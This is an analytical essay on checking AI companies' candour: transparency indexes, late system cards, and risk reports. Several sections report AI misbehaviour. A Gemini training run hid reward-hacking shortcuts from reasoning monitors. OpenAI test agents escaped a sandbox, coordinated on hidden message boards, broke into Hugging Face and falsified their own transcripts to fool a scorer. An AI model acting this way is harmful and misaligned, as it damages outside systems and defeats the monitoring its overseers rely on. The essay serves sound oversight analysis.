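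The fairest comparison would use the same companies and only the questions that stayed the same. Wan and colleagues make this comparison with examples rather than an average, and some of the examples clearly show companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. Its system cards also became less detailed on a topic closer to safety. The GPT-4 card described how OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people who misused the model, while the o3 card had much less on enforcement.

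The frontier companies probably became less open between the two editions, but by less than 17 points. Participation rates are simpler evidence because they do not depend on how anyone scores an answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies that the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent of those approached in 2025. Some of that drop may be because the researchers invited more companies and asked more demanding questions in 2025.

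### The AI Safety Index

The December 2025 edition of the Transparency Index appears to be the latest. A journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but the scores are the same and concern models that have since been replaced. The best comparison with more recent evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

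Its index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for dangers that could threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence, which includes companies' answers to a survey. They grade each company in each area from A to F, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, Meta with a D+ and xAI with an F.

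Information sharing is the part closest to the Transparency Index. The December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and the July 2026 grades come from the institute's two-page summary.

| Company | Transparency Index 2024 | Transparency Index 2025 | Author of the 2025 report | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
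|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers | A- | B+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company | B | B- |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company | D- | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Researchers | C | D |

Both indexes currently put Anthropic first among these five companies and xAI last. The indexes use very different methods, so those two placings are fairly reliable. The order of Google and OpenAI is less reliable because it depends on how much weight the reader gives to safety and to training data.

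A reader who disagrees with a score in the Transparency Index can find the exact answer behind it and dispute the point. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. A change from B to B- might mean that OpenAI became less open, or only that one expert took a harsher view. The panel also includes the president of Encode, an advocacy group. In February, Encode's Nathan Calvin disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework.

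The experts, however, can judge whether a published policy is any good, which a yes-or-no question can't measure. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development as their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this retreat. A company that openly weakens a promise deserves a lower grade for safety, but not necessarily for candour. Outsiders could see the change because the companies had published the promises.

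### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to use it and outside researchers are deciding what to test. Both indexes score companies months later, so a company can get credit for a card that came too late for those decisions. Only a few indicators in the Transparency Index, such as the one on risk tests, require publication at release.

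Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the model had come without a safety report, in apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google later published a model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. It gave little detail in places, and described the data for the first stage of training only as "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" of various types. Several of Google's answers for the Transparency Index reused that wording and earned no points. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August.

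In 2026 the law began to require a report by release day for the largest models, and Google's practice improved markedly. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and its general release on 13 October. Google published a post about the model's safety the same day. The full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is dated October and runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, independent testing, and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them.

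OpenAI released a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February and separate system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 and the finished model. The preview went only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, before the public launch on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The main complaint about OpenAI in 2026 has been that its cards lack promised assessments. Anthropic publishes system cards and regular risk reports. The Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's transparency industry-leading, citing the system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and the documents on intended model behavior that it publishes.

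The evidence on Meta and xAI is weaker. Their low grades for information sharing cover much more than the timing of system cards, and both companies released new models in July, after the cutoff for the experts' evidence. An outsider can check the timing of any release by noting when the first customers got access, including in a preview, and saving the first version of the card, since later versions may fill gaps without making it obvious that they existed.

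Even a card published on release day can be late for some purposes, because the company's staff may have been using the model for months. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely, rather than afterwards.

### Why a score doesn't measure truthfulness

The Transparency Index awards a company a point when its answer contains the required information. The researchers work from companies' reports and public documents, so they generally can't check answers against internal records. A company could therefore earn a point for a false answer that includes the required details, but it usually earns none for honestly declining to answer.

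IBM earned a point for publishing the results of its risk tests, but the point doesn't measure whether the tests were hard or the results good. The passage that Wan and colleagues quote gives seven scores from a single set of tests, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. The scores are for a Granite 3.0 model, although the index assessed Granite 3.3. Nothing suggests that they are false, and publishing them was better than keeping them secret. IBM also laid out almost all its answers like the researchers' samples, which is sensible and makes the answers easy to score, but mainly shows that IBM filled in the form carefully.

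The scoring also treats different kinds of nondisclosure alike. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators, and for some it gave a specific reason, such as the risk that attackers could use details of the training data to corrupt a model. Anthropic's report has the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. A specific reason is more candid, because outsiders can examine it and disagree, but it doesn't normally earn a point. However, a company can usually get the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure, or if it says that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it.

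Google's disclosure about Gemini 4 Argon is a different sort of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour, including shortcuts.

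The model could improve its score under the penalty by either not taking shortcuts or not writing about them. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have made the training look successful. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

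No outsider could have discovered this error. Google could have published only the 61 per cent fall, which was accurate and flattering. It also published the second figure, which revealed a mistake and a weakness in a method that developers use to monitor their models. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left all of this out. No indicator in the Transparency Index asks about errors in training, so the disclosure would not have raised Google's score. By contrast, all 13 companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, so those two points can't be used to tell a candid company from a secretive one.

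The admission was not entirely against Google's interests, because Google found the error itself and the story supports a policy it already had. Outsiders also can't check the percentages. The disclosure is good evidence that Google was candid about how its models' reasoning can mislead a monitor, but much weaker evidence of its candor about unrelated matters such as security breaches. Google's next safety report will be a useful test, because readers will now notice if it omits the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned.

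## Checking a company's account of an incident

An incident that reaches another company's systems is easier to check than Google's training error because the victim has its own records. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Outsiders can compare Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's, with a report by investigators given access by OpenAI, and with later discoveries by people who had no such access.

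The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment meant to have no internet access. Some tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through a shared server that supplied software packages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

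### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date of OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference, comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages on the shared server, and some reached the internet against the rules | Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access | 5 August, with more on 26 August |
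| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the server, and a security tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | By 26 August |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the server | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July | By 26 August |
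| 8–13 July | Agents got out again, organised themselves and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the attack, by its own account | 21 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | It knew of the notice by 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer | Not applicable |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert | An ExploitGym run had gone wrong; it saw no link to Hugging Face yet | 5 August, with more on 26 August |
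| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and compared findings with Hugging Face | Its agents were probably responsible | 21 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted publicly that its models had carried out the attack | Preliminary findings | Same day |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff described the message boards at Black Hat | Its investigation was still going on | Same day |
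| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports | The findings of both reports, since it had reviewed the outsiders' drafts | Same day |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion run from start to finish by AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were or which model powered them. In its admission five days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was accurate, but it left out that OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems.

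The third column shows what somebody at OpenAI knew, which may differ from what its leaders knew. The responders who handled the June alert connected it to a message board. OpenAI says that a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still weren't aware of the board or of what the agents' communication meant. Hugging Face can confirm its contacts with OpenAI on 17 and 20 July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and June.

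### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI's 37-page report covers the longest period. It begins in April, with the first file that agents are known to have left on the server, and continues through the attack, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the response and the plans to prevent a repeat. The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), runs to 91 pages and concentrates on what the agents did and why during the week of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

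Some of the most damaging facts about OpenAI appear in its own report. OpenAI disclosed the June alert and its decision to let the test continue, and it admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of the behaviour. When the proper tools did not work, agents that probed their surroundings sometimes completed the task and got credit for it. This probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

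OpenAI's report attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a "collective" but doesn't give the number of agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 had communicated on the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

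The reports differ on motive. OpenAI wrote in July that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not actually using a scorer that read the records, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

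Motive matters because developers rely on such records to supervise their models, and an agent that tries to hide that it stole a test answer might also deceive the people monitoring it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI also reported little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

The two accounts of the tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the agents' transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, though all were small and obvious trials. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI doesn't say that they do, although it received a draft with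 this finding a week before it published its own report.

Both reports leave open why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, while the attack was still under way. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention it. If a member of staff stopped those runs, someone at OpenAI was dealing with them a week before the alert. If a crash or an automatic limit stopped them, the stoppage isn't evidence of what the company knew.

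OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has tested this claim either. It may well be right, but OpenAI made it after the breach, when it knew exactly what the monitor needed to catch.

### What the investigators could see

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days there in total, the last two on 15 and 16 August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

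OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the server and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But almost all the material came from the final week, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. This may be why *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the report, gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

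The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. It used this right to withhold some details of how the research model was trained and used, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

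METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so AI agents did most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. This dependence on a model under investigation is a bigger concern than the free use of OpenAI's models.

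In an unusually frank footnote, the investigators describe another pressure on them. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Such a pressure is more likely to soften a report's wording than to change its figures, so a reader can reasonably rely on the counts while giving slightly less weight to the praise for OpenAI.

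The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. In the first sample, 15 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI ran a larger version of this test and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators matched 99 of 100 messages to a likely author.

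Comparing the two sets of records is a good way to find gaps, but both came from OpenAI, so it can't rule out that someone removed the same material from both. The agents could also have altered the board, since they had administrator access to the server by the time OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely.

### Narrow scope and wider access

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, to complain that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. The office asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything and why the period was so short.

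The investigators see the access more favourably. Wijk and colleagues call it a strong precedent and credit OpenAI with answering questions freely, sharing unredacted transcripts and bringing them in while its own inquiry was still going on. Platformer likewise describes the access as an additional voluntary step. The extra visits improved the report. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records, so a report based on the original two days would have missed one of the main findings.

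But these two views mostly concern different things. OpenAI twice gave the investigators more time and data, but it did not extend the dates or add questions. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Just before the work began, METR had listed both as questions for such an investigation.

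The investigators' report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but weak evidence about how candid OpenAI was. The investigators did not examine what staff knew in May or June, and they did not see or check OpenAI's report before it came out. This narrow scope mattered more because, within two weeks, outsiders found that something important had happened outside the week they covered.

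### Ignorance and silence

OpenAI made different parts of this story public after delays of a day to several months. For each delay, an outsider can ask whether OpenAI didn't know the information, thought it unimportant, had a legitimate reason to keep it secret, or hid it.

Ignorance best explains the delay between the break-in on 11 July and OpenAI's discovery of it on 20 July. Representative Casar's office reached the same view in a letter based on the two companies' disclosures. The best evidence is that OpenAI kept running ExploitGym until 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own systems. OpenAI would surely have stopped the test sooner if it had known what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The delay was a failure of monitoring rather than of candour, like Anthropic's late discovery of its own models' break-ins.

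OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. It deserves some credit for acting promptly, but only limited credit, because Hugging Face had already come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, and OpenAI's role would probably have become public anyway.

Some staff did know about the warnings of May and June. Before the attack, they appear to have thought the behaviour unimportant, since the on-call staff let the test continue and the leaders did not understand what the messages meant. That was poor judgement, but few companies would announce a misbehaving test that had apparently harmed nobody outside the company. On 6 July, OpenAI did tell the maker of the server software about a vulnerability, which was the most important disclosure for security at the time.

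The warnings were clearly important after 21 July, but OpenAI left them out of its admission. It must have known about the outage, because its responders had dealt with it two weeks earlier, although it may not yet have connected the outage with the attack. Its 28 July update didn't mention the outage either. By 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) had written a letter quoting published accounts of an agent that left notes on escaping OpenAI's controls, and of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. At the Black Hat conference on 5 August, OpenAI described the message boards.

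Two weeks is not long for an investigation of this size, and OpenAI had good reason to hold back technical details until the maker of the server software could fix its flaws. But those flaws didn't justify leaving out that an alert had gone off in June, which OpenAI could have disclosed in one sentence.

The full report took five weeks, and OpenAI was under pressure to move faster. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack. A day later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) noted that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points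 to its earlier post. But most of the delay was probably necessary, because OpenAI had more to reconstruct, including months of training runs, and the investigators found that its understanding was changing while they were there.

### What came out later

OpenAI's silence about an incident on a German wiki is harder to excuse. Two researchers searching the open web found that AI agents had taken over the abandoned wiki and used it to exchange messages. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, counts 15,000 edits and reports that OpenAI knew about the May incident but did not disclose it. Senator Blumenthal's office counts nearly 20,000 posts and says the researchers believe that OpenAI knew by June and cut off its agents' access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports that OpenAI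 confirmed the incident in early September.

If that account is right, OpenAI didn't stay silent out of ignorance, at least as a company. Staff may have thought the wiki unimportant in June. Satter and Seetharaman, two Reuters journalists, compare this kind of activity to spam and say it falls short of hacking. But by 26 August OpenAI was treating unauthorised communication between agents as a cause of the attack. Its report discusses how agents learned in training to use improvised channels, but illustrates this with an invented message and doesn't mention the wiki, which would have been a real example.

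OpenAI's best defence is that its August report was about the attack on Hugging Face, and that it said it was still reviewing how it handles incidents in training. The people who wrote the report may not have known about the wiki. Even so, leaving out the wiki is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's candour in this episode, because the wiki incident involved the same kind of behaviour as the attack, somebody at the company apparently knew about it, and people outside the company revealed it first. Internal messages about the wiki from June to August would show whether anyone decided to leave it out.

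In an earlier statement, on 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the attack, which involved breaking into a whole platform. The wiki doesn't contradict this, since nobody needed to hack it. But a casual reader would have concluded that the agents had behaved acceptably elsewhere, apart from the few misused accounts that OpenAI listed. At about the same time, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

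On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman cited six sets of investigators in reporting that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites to communicate. Nolan (2026) put the number at 12 or more the same day. OpenAI promised a reporting framework and disclosed six incidents under it later that month. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the framework was voluntary and that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

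On 24 September, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Australia's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. Two days later, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported OpenAI's own disclosure about US government websites. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agents had obtained data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack a Department of Education website. Altman said that a review of how agents had used the internet during training and testing was "extensive and ongoing".

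Outside researchers confirmed part of this from public web archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 30 September 2026) described failed attempts to hack an Education Department site and Canada's national library and archives, and aggressive probing of many other government sites. The researchers found no case in their data of agents reaching non-public information. This is compatible with Australia's report, because that report concerned a different government and web archives capture only some of what agents do.

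OpenAI disclosed the activity on the federal sites a few days before these researchers did, which is an improvement on the wiki case. But by then Congress, state attorneys general and several teams of researchers were scrutinizing the company, and it may have expected them to find the activity. The disclosure would be better evidence of a lasting change if OpenAI kept reporting such incidents once fewer people were looking for them.

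Future investigators may have less evidence of agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues learned about the agents' motives mainly by reading their written reasoning. Fortune reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. In a similar incident, outsiders could still count the messages and trace the break-in, but they might not be able to tell what the agents were trying to achieve.

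### Questions to ask of an incident report

METR has published its own list of what an investigation should establish about the AI system. As The Decoder summarises it, the list includes which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. A reader who wants to judge the company's candour as well can add these:

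- Who discovered the incident: the company, the victim or a stranger?
- When did anyone at the company first see a sign of it, and when did someone with the authority to stop it find out?
- Who chose the dates that the report covers, and what happened just before and just after them?
- Which of the company's claims did an outsider check, and against whose records?
- Did anyone test whether those records were complete?
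- Could the company cut or reword the outsiders' findings, and do the outsiders say what it removed?
- What do the outsiders need from the company, such as money, tools or access next time?
- Where do the accounts disagree, and did the company know about the disagreement before it published?
- Does the company say that there were no other incidents, or only that there were none as serious?

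## Checking a company's claims about risk

A claim that a model poses little danger is harder to check than an account of an attack. The harm hasn't happened, so no victim has logs to compare, and much of the evidence about whether it could happen is confidential. Outsiders can check such a claim by reading the company's published argument and, sometimes, the verdict of a reviewer who has seen more than the public has. Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, can be checked both ways.

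### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it runs to 186 pages, according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One section covers the risk that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, especially while working inside Anthropic. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk as low.

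Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which broadly means skill at working against their developer without anyone noticing. In claims 2 to 4, Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, or from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. Claims 5 and 6 are about whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Claims 7 and 8 are that Anthropic has thought of the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

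Anthropic's argument depends heavily on claim 3, which is about undiscovered misalignment. Anthropic says its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from that kind of misalignment, so if claim 3 is wrong, safety depends largely on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It says that each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the evidence this way works only if the four can't all fail for the same reason. The current models could mislead Anthropic by recognising tests and behaving well in them, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

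The previous report had rated the risk as "very low". Anthropic said it raised the rating because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Anthropic evidently trusted those arguments less than this wording suggests, and it deserves credit for raising the rating accordingly.

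Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for the review. With that access, it might catch an omission that an outsider would miss. But Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, and if it had the kind of misalignment the report is meant to rule out, its review couldn't be trusted.

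### METR's verdict

On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

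METR's October reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR wants for a thorough investigation of an incident, including being able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. The October reviewers could do none of these. Claude had broader access to Anthropic's internal records for its own review than METR had for this one.

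An example with invented numbers shows why METR's reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if it is capable enough (a 1 per cent chance), is misaligned (20 per cent if it is capable enough) and gets past the safeguards (30 per cent if both are true). The risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 per cent. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 3 per cent. If the company had instead shown that the chance of misalignment was one in a thousand, the risk from the more capable model would be only 0.015 per cent.

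A low rating that rests on limited capabilities needs to be reassessed for each more capable model. METR's agreement applied to the models as of mid-July. By the time the review came out, METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### The withheld examples

The public version of Anthropic's risk report omits some examples that are in the internal version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redaction therefore gave public readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, in addition to the uncertainty that redactions normally cause.

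Security concerns may have justified withholding the details of the examples, but not the general point that they counted against the monitoring. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review or cut any part of it, but it let METR make this point publicly, so it can hardly have thought it too dangerous to publish. Anthropic could have corrected the impression with one sentence in the risk report.

The staff who made the redactions may have checked each passage for sensitive details without anyone considering what impression the remaining text would give. If so, the result came from carelessness rather than dishonesty. Drafts and comments on the redactions could show whether anyone raised the problem.

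The rest of the report makes it less likely that Anthropic was deliberately trying to flatter itself. The company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and lowered its earlier assessment of that safeguard as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses the company's entries on training mistakes and on a case of agents working without monitoring. He found Anthropic's report candid, provided that the company had not silently left out the worst. METR's review weakens that assumption a little, because at least some of what Anthropic withheld was unfavourable.

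### Right conclusions with weak arguments

An earlier review gives a clearer example of how a company can be right about a risk without having shown it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that people tend to answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

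METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to go on. It agreed because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do the work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The stronger evidence for the conclusion therefore came from outside the report.

A company that publishes an inadequate argument about risk may still be candid. It may have stronger evidence that it can't publish, and a reviewer with access should be able to confirm that this evidence exists. It may have nothing stronger and say so, which is candid even if the safety work is poor. But if it has nothing stronger and writes as though the matter were settled, it is overstating its case, even if its conclusion turns out to be true. A company that published everything it had can also reach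 a wrong conclusion by honest mistake.

The miscounted answer favoured Anthropic, but one small error is more likely to come from carelessness than from slanting. Several errors that all made the risk look smaller would be much stronger evidence of slanting.

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's risk ratings while doubting the reasons for them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first exercise of this kind, put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR endorsed that level but questioned parts of the argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

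METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) again agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but it says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This objection is closer to the report's conclusions than the earlier complaint about a survey, and it is more serious because Anthropic set the threshold itself.

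### Anthropic's response

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the October review, though it commented on the text beforehand. METR made some small changes to wording, clarity and method in response, but says that it changed none of its conclusions and that Anthropic redacted nothing.

The closest thing to a public answer is the policy on evaluators that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access, and they would share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The policy addresses the complaint that outsiders see too little, but not METR's criticism of the argument.

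METR had taken on the October review before that announcement and expected different terms in future. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

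The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a rival. But the redactions make METR's conclusions much harder for readers to check, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

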